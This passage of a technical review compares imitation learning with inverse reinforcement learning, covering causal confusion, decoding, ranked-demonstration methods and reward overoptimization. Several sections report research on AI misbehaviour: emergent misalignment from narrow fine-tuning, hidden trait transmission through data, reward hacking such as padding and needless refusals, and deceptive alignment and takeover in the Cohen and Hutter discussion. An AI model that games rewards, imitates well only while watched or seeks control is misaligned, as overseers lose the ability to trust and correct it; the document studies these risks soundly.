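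Likelihood can favour the worse driver. Suppose, as a made-up example, that in 95% of video frames the demonstrator does the same thing as in the frame before. A policy that repeats the last action with probability 0.95 has an average log-loss of 0.20 per frame. Another policy predicts the action from a blurry view of the road, assigns its prediction a probability of 0.9 and is right in 90% of frames. Its log-loss is 0.33, so it ranks lower. Yet the first policy starts and stops braking at random, regardless of who is in the road. The total variation bound doesn't rule this out, because a loss of 0.20 per frame adds up to 20 over a hundred frames, and the bound then allows even the worst possible performance.

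De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but one version also received the demonstrator's previous action as input (in the games, as a small symbol on the screen). All the networks reached almost zero error on held-back records. The networks without the previous action approached the demonstrator's performance as the data grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted held-back records better but played worse.

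The researchers also cite Wang and colleagues' results from a video game's realistic driving environment. One network saw the car's recent path and the other did not.

| Network | Prediction error on held-back records (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

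The collision counts varied widely, but every driving measure favours the network that predicted the demonstrator less well.

To fix the problem, de Haan and colleagues trained one network on random subsets of the input features, so that it could act as if any given feature were hidden. They then used information from outside the recordings to find out which features to hide, either by asking the expert about selected states or by running the policies and observing their total reward. On the two control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough. On the Atari games, trial runs helped but asking the expert did not.

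Later work has tried to reduce causal confusion without trials. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on learners that copy the previous action, which it describes as a widespread form of the problem, and its method uses only recordings. *GABRIL* (2025) adds data on where the human demonstrator was looking. Causal confusion can also affect inferred rewards. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which rewards learned from people's preferences depended on the wrong features, even with many comparisons.

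### Copying the demonstrator's mistakes

An imitator can also start out better than its demonstrator and get worse as it trains. If the policy that gives B 99 times in 100 trains on the ten records, it learns to give A more often, and its true value falls from 0.998 until it reaches the demonstrator's level, 0.92. Over a long task, the demonstrator's level can be low, as with the error-prone arithmetic teacher.

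### Narrow examples with broad effects

Developers *fine-tune* a language model on example answers by training it further to make those answers more likely. This is behaviour cloning, and it can change how the model acts on inputs unlike the examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. In answers to questions unrelated to code, the model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. They called the effect *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise from training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

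A model that writes flawed code but is otherwise helpful can fit the code examples just as well as one that writes flawed code and is hostile everywhere. How the network generalises determines which one training produces.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained the open models on 5,400 pieces of code, then asked each model to complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, one model wrote that it would end the friendship, but a copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Another language model graded the completions, and the researchers counted a model as misaligned only if it did significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code.

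GPT-4o became misaligned after training on insecure code. Only two of the open models, both above 200 billion parameters, did so in both of their training runs, and three more did so in one run. The misalignment tended to appear after the model had learned most of the task. In one run of the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had made 93% of its progress on insecure code by step 8 of 40, and significant misalignment appeared only later. Stopping training early to avoid misalignment worked much less well for models trained to give reckless medical advice.

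| Result | Insecure code | Reckless medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| How often misalignment appeared | 28% of runs | all 12 models |
| Average share of the task learned before it appeared | 93% | 39% |
| Cases avoidable while keeping 90% of the task | 71% | none |

Schreiber and Goldstein suggest the difference arises because medical advice is much closer in meaning to the test questions about safety and harm. "Avoidable" also means only that the researchers found no statistically significant misalignment. When they used hostile prompts, one of the models whose training they had stopped early behaved much like the fully trained version.

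This looks like a Goodhart profile, with training steps as the optimisation pressure. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a run that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. The two results are compatible, because a model whose training stops early can do most of the task and still fit the examples less closely than a fully trained one.

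Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made the broadest comparison, with eight open models and 13 sets of narrow examples. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on 3,202 test items and left out items from the same subject area as the training data. They report the increase in bad behaviour as a share of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average increase ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no increase, so the bad answers caused nearly all of it.

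Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability rather than changed behaviour, since the model also lost almost seven percentage points on ability tests. Qwen's resistance may be due to the fine-tuning method, which left much of that model's unusual design untouched. Each combination of model and data had only one training run.

Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between model size and susceptibility, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship. The two studies don't contradict each other, because models above 200 billion parameters accounted for most of the earlier correlation and the largest model in the later study had 70 billion. Both also found that insecure code has little effect on most open models. The models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions from the original study, but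 their discrimination score still rose by 0.18, a change those questions did not detect.

Small features of the examples can strongly affect what a model learns. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment caused by the risky ones, and further risky examples did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, this lasting effect largely disappeared, and risky examples could misalign the model again.

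Removing harmful content from examples doesn't always prevent a model that imitates them from becoming misaligned. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666, but other models trained to imitate the remaining sequences could still become misaligned.

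### Using the imitator's probability as a reward

So far, we have discussed policies trained to make the recorded actions probable. A developer could instead take a trained imitator and search for its most probable output. This search scores each output on its own probability instead of rewarding a faithful spread of outputs, and the two goals can lead to very different behaviour.

With an entropy bonus, a policy whose reward is the logarithm of the imitator's probability recovers the imitator, as explained earlier. Without the bonus, it does best by always giving the single most probable output. In the running example, that output is B, and always giving it happens to be an improvement.

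The most probable output can still be very unusual. If Match answers the question 100 times, the most probable sequence is 100 Bs, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 Bs and 40 As. But there are so many mixed sequences that Match would almost never produce 100 Bs. Similarly, choosing the most predictable continuation at every point produces text that people rarely write.

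Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* using GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They generated 5,000 passages with each of several methods and compared them with human text. *Perplexity* measures how unpredictable a text is to the model. A value of 12 means that each token is, on average, as unpredictable as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens.

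| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages stuck in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Most probable token at each step | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, which keeps 16 probable partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Ordinary sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Searching for probable text produced loops, partly because GPT-2 assigned a phrase a higher probability each time it had already appeared. Ordinary sampling avoided loops but often produced nonsense, because it sometimes drew from the huge number of individually improbable tokens. *Nucleus sampling* draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 95%. Its output came closest to human text because it was about as probable as human text, not as probable as possible.

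Researchers disagree about the cause. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so good text is never the most predictable. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, argue that likelihood training makes repetition too probable. When they added a penalty for repetition, searching for probable text gave much better results.

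*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida and Goyal, 2023) shows that even a perfect model can have a useless most probable output. Suppose one document in a million is blank, and the rest are spread evenly over $10^{30}$ different texts. The blank document is then by far the most probable. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) describes a similar result in machine translation, where exact search for the most probable translation often returned nothing. Yoshida and Goyal got more fluent and relevant text by searching only among outputs of a given length, but in a 7-billion-parameter model, other kinds of degenerate text were still the most probable.

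More recently, researchers have used a model's own confidence as a reward for further training. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found that this improved reasoning without any correct answers to learn from. But *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that such rewards eventually lead to collapse, however carefully researchers tune the training. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, answers became too short. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35, and a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.00003. Averaging over tokens would probably reduce that bias, but two rewards that averaged the model's uncertainty over tokens led it to pad its answers with repeated text.

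In a related method, the model answers each problem several times and treats its most common answer as correct. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), performance improved at first and then fell rapidly. The majority answers were already becoming less accurate before the sharp drop, so the model was increasingly training on its own mistakes. Excluding the wrong majority answers kept performance stable.

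*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains why such a model can end up giving the same answer to every problem. A general preference for one answer earns reward on all problems at once, while knowledge about a single problem earns reward only on that problem. The collapse stopped when the researchers prevented the model from shifting all its answers in the same direction, and returned when they allowed it again. An error can reinforce itself because these rewards change as the model trains, whereas a finished imitator's probabilities stay fixed.

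### Imitation with a learned judge

GAIL, the adversarial method described earlier, rewards the learner for behaviour that a classifier labels as the demonstrator's. Because the classifier has learned from limited examples, the learner can succeed either by acting like the demonstrator or by finding behaviour that the classifier mislabels.

Suppose a learner starts by giving 50-word answers to the question in the running example. A classifier could separate these perfectly from the demonstrator's answers by rating longer answers as more likely to be the demonstrator's. It would then give the 1,000-word padded answer the highest score. GAIL corrects this by retraining the classifier as the learner changes, so padded answers soon enter the training data and the classifier learns to score them lower. If a developer stops retraining the classifier but keeps optimising the policy, the classifier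 becomes an ordinary inferred reward, with the same weakness outside the examples.

A learned classifier also has an advantage over likelihood, because it evaluates the learner in the states the learner reaches. A car that never brakes soon gets into situations the demonstrator never encountered, and a classifier can detect the difference. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, GAIL overcame causal confusion on a simulated hopping robot after about 1,500 trial runs, but it did no better than chance on the Atari games.

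If a live demonstrator replaced the classifier, a learner rewarded for doing what the person would do could also gain by making the person easier to predict. An imitator that learns from fixed recordings can't gain this way.

### Are very capable imitators safe?

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a highly advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever had total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had it. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human, and easy to distinguish from one. An advanced imitator should imitate better than that.

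If an imitator is within total variation distance $d$ of a human, its probability of a takeover exceeds the human's by at most $d$. This bound is less reassuring for rare disasters than for average performance. If $d$ is one in a million and people run the system ten million times, the bound allows ten takeovers on average. Random slips are very unlikely to produce a takeover, because it requires many skilful steps toward the same goal, so the danger depends on whether an imitator's errors could be systematic and goal-directed.

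Most of the objections that Cohen and Hutter consider describe ways in which this might happen.

| Objection | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|
| Predicting people well requires decisions about what to think about, and a part of the system that makes them might seek more resources | That part has only ever affected a short computation, so it has no reason to model effects on the outside world |
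| The system might take seriously the idea that other intelligent beings are generating its data in order to manipulate it later | This explanation is more complicated than one without the beings |
| The system might conclude that it is writing the story of an AI that takes over | A human author's story contains no plan that would work in reality |
| A system that can simulate human planning contains a planner, which might pursue its own ends | Human planning is far from optimal, and calculating a plan does not carry it out |

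Cohen and Hutter also discuss an argument by the machine learning researcher David Krueger that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would", so a learner that favours simple explanations might adopt it. The best way to achieve a goal might then involve taking control of everything. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all its data, and the data would contradict this rule because people never plan in that extreme way. They expect an advanced learning algorithm to find a better explanation if it is only a small change away.

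The argument also works with only a small error. Suppose the demonstrator looks ten steps ahead, and the consequences of every recorded choice ended within ten steps. A planner with no time limit would have made the same choices, so the two policies have equal likelihood and the records can't correct a learner that infers the wrong one. Suppose both planners can then take an action with an immediate reward of -5 and a reward of +1 per step from step 11 to step 100. The ten-step planner refuses because it counts only the immediate loss. The planner with no time limit accepts for a net gain of 85, and it would also accept other long-term schemes, such as gathering power for later use.

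Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a network could develop *deceptive alignment*, in which part of it has its own goal and understands that it is in training. That part imitates well to avoid being changed, then pursues its goal after release. Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples concerned reinforcement learning, not imitation. They see little reason why such a part would come to believe in a world that continues after each calculation. They also argue that its only useful contribution during training would be to approve the network's prediction of human behaviour. A fixed "yes" would do that equally well, so training should gradually remove everything else the part does. They acknowledge that this last argument is not conclusive and depends on the network's design, since parameters that serve several purposes complicate it.

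Much of the dispute depends on whether the records include choices that distinguish human planning from similar but dangerous kinds. Broad data on human behaviour would distinguish many of them, because people constantly pass up opportunities that an unlimited planner would take. Where the data fit several policies equally well, the result depends on the learning algorithm's inductive bias. The emergent misalignment experiments are a reason for caution here, because their models fitted narrow examples and generalised in ways that few people would have chosen. But those models learned from deliberately bad examples, while Cohen and Hutter have in mind an imitator of ordinary people that predicts much better than those models do.

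Their conclusion also applies only to systems whose sole training target is human behaviour. They consider artificial agents that plan over the long term dangerous and want regulators to treat them differently from imitators. If developers train an imitator further on a reward, or select the highest-scoring of many outputs, the system's objective is no longer to be indistinguishable from a human, and the argument for its safety fails.

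## What have experiments with rewards learned from demonstrations found?

Researchers usually compare imitation with inferred rewards on video games and simulated robots, because they know the true reward in these settings and can hide it from the learner. They train one policy to copy the demonstrations and another on a reward inferred from them, then score both by the hidden reward. The policies trained on inferred rewards often score much higher, but in most of these experiments they also had more information or more practice.

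### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Most IRL methods look for a reward under which the demonstrator does nearly as well as possible, so a poor demonstrator leads them to a poor reward. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, looked instead for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Their method, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), needs demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A network assigns a reward $\hat r(s)$ to each state. If demonstration $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, training raises

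$$\frac{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_i}\hat r(s)+\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)},$$

which is the probability that a softmax chooser would pick $\tau_j$. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the finished reward.

For each of eight Atari games, the demonstrations were 12 recordings of a program at successive stages of its training, ranked by true score. The researchers took thousands of pairs of clips from these recordings and hid the on-screen score from the reward network. They gave the same 12 recordings to T-REX and to their imitator, *behaviour cloning from observation* (BCO), which has to infer the demonstrator's actions from the recorded states. GAIL performed badly with poor demonstrations, so they gave it ten recordings from the best stage instead, with the actions included.

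| Game | Best demonstration | BCO | GAIL | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 355.5 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 0.28 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 0.28 | 586.8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −21 | −2.0 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 150 | 0 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 0 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 370.2 | 1,032.5 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in every game except Hero, while BCO never reached the demonstrations' average. These scores come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run may be worse. When the demonstrations were recordings of human novices, T-REX beat the best human in three of five games.

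A ranking that places one demonstration above another rules out a constant reward, which standard IRL can't do. The worse recordings also show mistakes, so the network can learn what to avoid. When the researchers scrambled the ranking for a simulated hopping robot, performance held up fairly well until about 15% of pairs were in the wrong order. They also had paid workers rank the Atari recordings from video. The workers agreed with the true scores on only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

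T-REX relies on the same kind of extrapolation that made the length reward fail in the running example. Ranking the ten answers by true value would put every B above every A. A reward that rises with length fits that ranking perfectly but still puts AllC first. In five of the Atari games, the features that distinguished mediocre play from bad play also identified good play, and the inferred reward tracked the true score far beyond the demonstrations. But in Pong the reward was highest for long games with no clear winner, and in Hero the policy scored zero.

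### Making the ranking automatically

Ranking demonstrations takes work, and people may find recordings of similar quality hard to rank. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, automated the ranking with D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation). D-REX first trains an imitator, then replaces a growing share of its actions with random ones. It ranks the resulting recordings from least noise (best) to most noise (worst) and passes them to T-REX. The method assumes that the demonstrator does better than chance and that more noise makes behaviour worse.

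In the running example, suppose D-REX ranks Match's answers above answers picked at random from A, B and C. If each answer has its own reward, the best fit again puts B above A by 0.405, and it puts C as far below both as the fitting method allows. This order is correct, but only because the method treats C's absence as a rejection, as with the maximum-entropy centroid. If the reward must be proportional to length, the best fit is about −0.44 per 100 words, which ranks AllC last but also ranks AllB below Match and Leak.

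Brown and colleagues gave D-REX one demonstration for each of two simulated robots and ten for each of seven Atari games. They generated 100 noisy recordings for each task and compared D-REX with ordinary behaviour cloning and GAIL. Six of the nine results were as follows.

| Task | Best demonstration | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 1,167.9 | 943.8 | 2,700.2 | 2,072.0 |
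| Running robot | 187.7 | −115.9 | 85.2 | 972.9 |
| Breakout | 59 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 94.7 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 1,013.8 | 737.5 | 22,543.8 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 426.5 | 364.8 | 1,122.5 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks, counting only the best of three runs. Its result on the hopping robot varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,574. In Q\*bert, the policy found a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Exploiting it raises the game's score without better play, so even the "true" reward in these experiments is a proxy for playing well.

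Players who survive longer in these games often score more, so a reward for staying alive might explain the gains. To check this, the researchers trained a policy on a reward of 1 for every time step. D-REX did better in every game except Pong, which suggests its reward contained more specific information about good play.

They also prove that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, optimising an inferred reward is certain to improve on the demonstrator if the demonstrator's shortfall from the best policy is large enough relative to the error in the reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, the largest error in any state must be below 1/200 of that shortfall, even in the most favourable case. The demonstrations alone can't show whether a reward meets this condition. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) adds that in more complex tasks, performance may not fall steadily as noise increases, and then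 D-REX's automatic ranking would be wrong.

### Reusing a reward in a new environment

An inferred reward should be most useful when the environment changes and copying the old actions no longer works. But potential shaping can make two rewards agree in one environment and disagree in another, as the cleaning robot showed. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate the reward from the shaping. Their method, AIRL, trains a classifier to distinguish the learner from the demonstrator, as GAIL does, but builds it from a function of the form

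$$f(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The terms with $h$ can absorb potential shaping, so $g$ is the reward to keep. If the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment is deterministic and sufficiently connected, $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant. GAIL does not recover such a reward, because its classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere once the learner copies the demonstrator perfectly.

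In one test, the learner had to reach a goal in a maze after the researchers moved a wall to block the demonstrated route. In the other, a four-legged robot had to move forwards after the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. Of the inferred rewards, only AIRL's state-only reward consistently led a new policy to the goal in the changed maze. On the damaged robot, it trained a policy that turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, with an average score of 130.3 over five runs. Training on the true reward gave 315.5. A policy that GAIL had trained on the undamaged robot scored −58.8.

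This comparison is unfair to imitation because GAIL's policy was not trained with the damaged legs. Policies trained on rewards that could also depend on actions are a better control, because they too were trained in the new environments. In the maze they still headed for the blocked route, and on the damaged robot they failed to move forwards.

AIRL had no clear advantage over GAIL when the environment stayed the same. With 50 demonstrations per task, GAIL scored 1,358.7 on the four-legged robot and AIRL scored 1,238.6. On a running robot, GAIL scored 1,642.8 and AIRL scored 1,839.8, but AIRL's score fell to 891.9 when its reward could depend only on states. This restriction helps a reward transfer to other environments, but it can make the reward less useful in the environment where it was learned. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) therefore tries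 to learn a transferable reward that still depends on actions, by choosing the shaping term differently.

Later tests showed that rewards learned in this way can fail even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) trained new policies from scratch on the final rewards from such methods, and these policies were often far weaker than the demonstrator.

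The likely cause is that GAIL and AIRL update the reward and the policy in small alternating steps, so the reward only has to correct the current policy's mistakes. A new policy makes early mistakes that the old one no longer makes, and the final reward may no longer penalise them. *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) describes the same problem and reuses a reward from earlier in training. Older IRL methods avoided the problem by fully training a policy on every candidate reward, which takes much more training. Sapora and colleagues got better results from retraining by combining several reward networks, restarting the policy at random times and using a more stable loss.

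Rewards can also be uninformative away from the demonstrations. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the simple task of moving a point to the centre of a square. From four demonstrations, maximum-entropy IRL learned a reward that was high only near the demonstrated paths, so it gave little guidance to a policy that started elsewhere. Szot and colleagues instead adjusted the reward until a policy trained on it acted like the demonstrator. In difficult tests with new starting points or goals on two simulated robot tasks, this method succeeded more than twice as often as existing IRL methods. It also generalised more than twice as well as behaviour cloning.

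Other results are more favourable. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) repeated AIRL's two transfer tests with a related method and also found that the learned reward helped. In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022), a modified method learned rewards that could train new policies to the demonstrator's level in all but one of the original environments. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) found that a learned reward's distance from the true reward predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward performed, even in an unseen maze. But nobody can calculate that distance outside a simulation, because it requires the true reward.

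### Example answers for language models

For language models, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared imitation with IRL on the same example answers. Their main method, a version of inverse soft Q-learning (IQLearn), minimises

$$-\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\big(\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma v(s')\big)^2,$$

averaged over the examples. The first term is the ordinary log-loss. The expression in brackets is, up to scale, the reward that the policy implies, where $v$ is the value of the text so far. Penalising its square ties the probability of each token to its effect on the rest of the answer. With $\lambda=0$ the method becomes ordinary imitation. It can learn from a fixed set of examples, without generating any text during training.

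The researchers fine-tuned models of up to 3 billion parameters to summarise news articles and forum posts, solve school mathematics problems, and translate from English to German. The translation data contained 285 million examples. They measured accuracy on the mathematics problems and overlap with reference texts on the other tasks. IQLearn did slightly better than imitation on each task and produced more varied answers. GAIL also did well with some models, but only after the researchers had trained them by ordinary imitation. With other models, it was very hard to stabilise.

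With small samples of the news data, the scores of models trained by imitation fell as training continued, while IQLearn's did not. Adding an entropy bonus to imitation didn't prevent the decline. The curves compare the two methods on the same demonstrations under increasing optimisation pressure, but IQLearn's objective still includes the log-loss on the recorded answers, so longer training doesn't optimise the inferred reward alone. The result shows that IRL can regularise imitation, but not what would happen if a new policy maximised the inferred reward.

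Wulfmeier and colleagues also checked whether the inferred rewards could identify good answers, using a version of IQLearn that learns partly from the model's own outputs. On forum summaries, the rank correlation between reward and overlap with the reference was 0.64, compared with −0.05 for a reward taken from an ordinary imitator. On translation it was 0.43, and on mathematics only 0.17, possibly because only the final number counts. These correlations apply to the answers the trained models normally write. As the comparison of Match and Leak showed, a correlation can change completely when a policy starts to produce something else.

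The researchers present these rewards as a first step towards better training. More recent work on language models has addressed somewhat different questions. Kim and colleagues compared two kinds of inferred reward in a tool-use experiment, while Swamy and colleagues used mainly preference data in their summarisation experiments.

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies IRL to models that have already learned from a flawed reward. It compares a model before and after *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains the model using a reward model fitted to people's preferences. The method trains a network to pick out one answer from the model after RLHF among several from the model before it. The score the network assigns to each answer serves as the inferred reward.

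This reward had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the one it was meant to reconstruct. The researchers trained a new model on it, and that model won close to half of its comparisons with the original RLHF model. They then divided the reward into features to find those responsible for faults such as padding and needless refusals, and identified hacked answers with more than 90% precision. Four fine-tuning methods that target those features consistently reduced hacking, and the model's capabilities stayed within 3% of the original's.

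*IR3* aims to explain and repair a model that RLHF has already trained, so it bears only indirectly on the comparison with imitation. It shows that an accurately inferred reward can reproduce the demonstrator's faults. But a reward divided into features, unlike a copied policy, lets developers find and reduce some of those faults.

### Curves of true quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao and colleagues, contains the best-known measurements of how true quality changes with optimisation pressure. Their reward was learned from preferences, so the study shows what one could measure for rewards learned from demonstrations but is not evidence about them. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers treated a fixed "gold" reward model as the truth and had it label pairs of answers. They trained a proxy reward model on those labels,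 then tracked the gold reward as they optimised a policy against the proxy.

They measured optimisation pressure as $d$, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Under reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on factors such as the size of the proxy model. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The whole gain is gone at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

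A similar decline appears in DPO and related methods, which use no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that the same formula fitted the win rates well. A quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well. A quadratic that starts from zero gain returns to zero at only four times the peak's KL divergence, so the two formulas give different rates of decline after the peak. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. Smaller models also tended to extrapolate more from simple features such as length.

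Omitting the reward model therefore doesn't by itself protect a learner from the decline. Under DPO, a policy can keep improving its training score by making rejected answers less and less probable relative to preferred ones. Imitation likelihood can't keep improving in this way, because it is highest when the policy matches the recorded frequencies.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curve depends on the number of preferences. The corresponding question for a learner with demonstrations is how far each additional example would move the peak. That would depend on whether the new examples showed anything like the padded answer.

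### What the experiments do not separate

In most of these comparisons, the policy trained on an inferred reward had some advantage besides the reward. Several experiments partly controlled for this advantage.

| Experiment | Additional advantage over the imitator | Partial control |
|---|---|---|
| T-REX on Atari | Rankings, and 50 million frames of practice on the learned reward | Scrambled rankings, on the hopping robot |
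| D-REX on Atari | An assumption about noise, and 50 million frames of practice | The same kind of practice with a reward of 1 per step |
| AIRL after a change | Practice in the new environment | Practice there on rewards that could depend on actions |
| IQLearn on fixed examples | 4% to 44% more time per training step | The same examples, with no generated text |

The controls for T-REX, D-REX and AIRL show that the content of the reward matters, since practice with a worse reward or a scrambled ranking helps less. They don't show how well an imitator would do with the same advantages. T-REX's robot tests partly address this, because BCO trained only on the best recording and so made some use of the ranking. T-REX beat BCO and GAIL in six of eight settings, but its policies also received a hand-written penalty for using too much force. That penalty alone didn't make the robots move forwards.

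GAIL imitates demonstrations but also practises in the environment, as Ho and Ermon's experiments showed, so comparing it with D-REX partly controls for the effect of practice. GAIL beat D-REX on the hopping robot but did very badly on some Atari games, which may be due to unstable training rather than to imitation as a goal. *DERAIL* (2020), which introduced a set of small diagnostic tasks, found that the performance of both reward learning and imitation depends heavily on implementation details.

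None of these studies tracks true value throughout training for both an imitator and a policy separately trained on a reward learned from the same demonstrations. The T-REX and D-REX tables give scores after a set amount of training, so they don't show whether a policy had already passed its peak. Brown and colleagues compared inferred and true returns on play much better than the demonstrations, but for D-REX that play came from policies trained on the true reward. A policy trained on the inferred reward may behave very differently, as Karwowski and colleagues' simulations with random proxies illustrate. For a full comparison, researchers would have to give both policies equal practice and computation, record their true value throughout training, and continue well after the inferred reward stopped being a good guide to true value.

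## Can the two be combined so that a learner improves on its demonstrator safely?

In the running example, maximising likelihood yields Match and maximising the length reward yields AllC, but the ideal learner would choose AllB. Researchers have proposed several ways to use a reward to find improvements and the demonstrations to set limits. Each method's guarantee holds only if the learner already knows something that the demonstrations don't supply.

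### Ranking by the smallest gain over the demonstrator

Suppose the learner doesn't know the true reward but knows a class $\mathcal W$ of rewards that includes it. It can score each policy $\pi$ by its gain over the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ under the least favourable reward in the class:

$$G(\pi)=\min_{R\in\mathcal W}\big(J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_E,R)\big).$$

A copy of the demonstrator scores zero, because its return equals the demonstrator's under every reward. The highest-scoring policy therefore scores at least zero. Its true gain over the demonstrator can't be smaller than its score, so it never does worse than the demonstrator. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) describes the aim of *apprenticeship learning* as doing at least as well as the demonstrator under every reward in the class.

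In the running example, let each answer's reward lie between −2 and 2, with B's reward exceeding A's by the 0.405 inferred under the softmax model. The true values belong to this class after rescaling. The policies are ranked correctly, with AllB scoring 0.16, Match 0, Leak −0.04 and AllC −3.84. Replacing As with Bs increases reward under every reward function in the class, but padding greatly reduces it under many of them.

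A score above zero is possible only because the class leaves out rewards that prefer A. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered rewards of the form $w\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ lists known features, such as whether a car has just collided, and $w$ gives their unknown weights. If $w$ can be any vector of length at most 1, the opposite of every reward is also in the class, and the score becomes

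$$G(\pi)=-\lVert\mu_\phi(\pi)-\mu_\phi(\pi_E)\rVert,$$

where $\mu_\phi$ is a policy's expected discounted features. No policy scores above zero, and those that match the demonstrator's features tie for first place.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats until the margin is below a chosen $\varepsilon$. The learner can then come within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's return by using a mixture of these policies, picking one at the start of each task. The demonstrator need not be optimal, and the algorithm may never find the true weights. With ten features, $\gamma=0.9$ and returns of at most 10, about 12,000 demonstrations are enough to come within 1 of the demonstrator's return with 95% probability.

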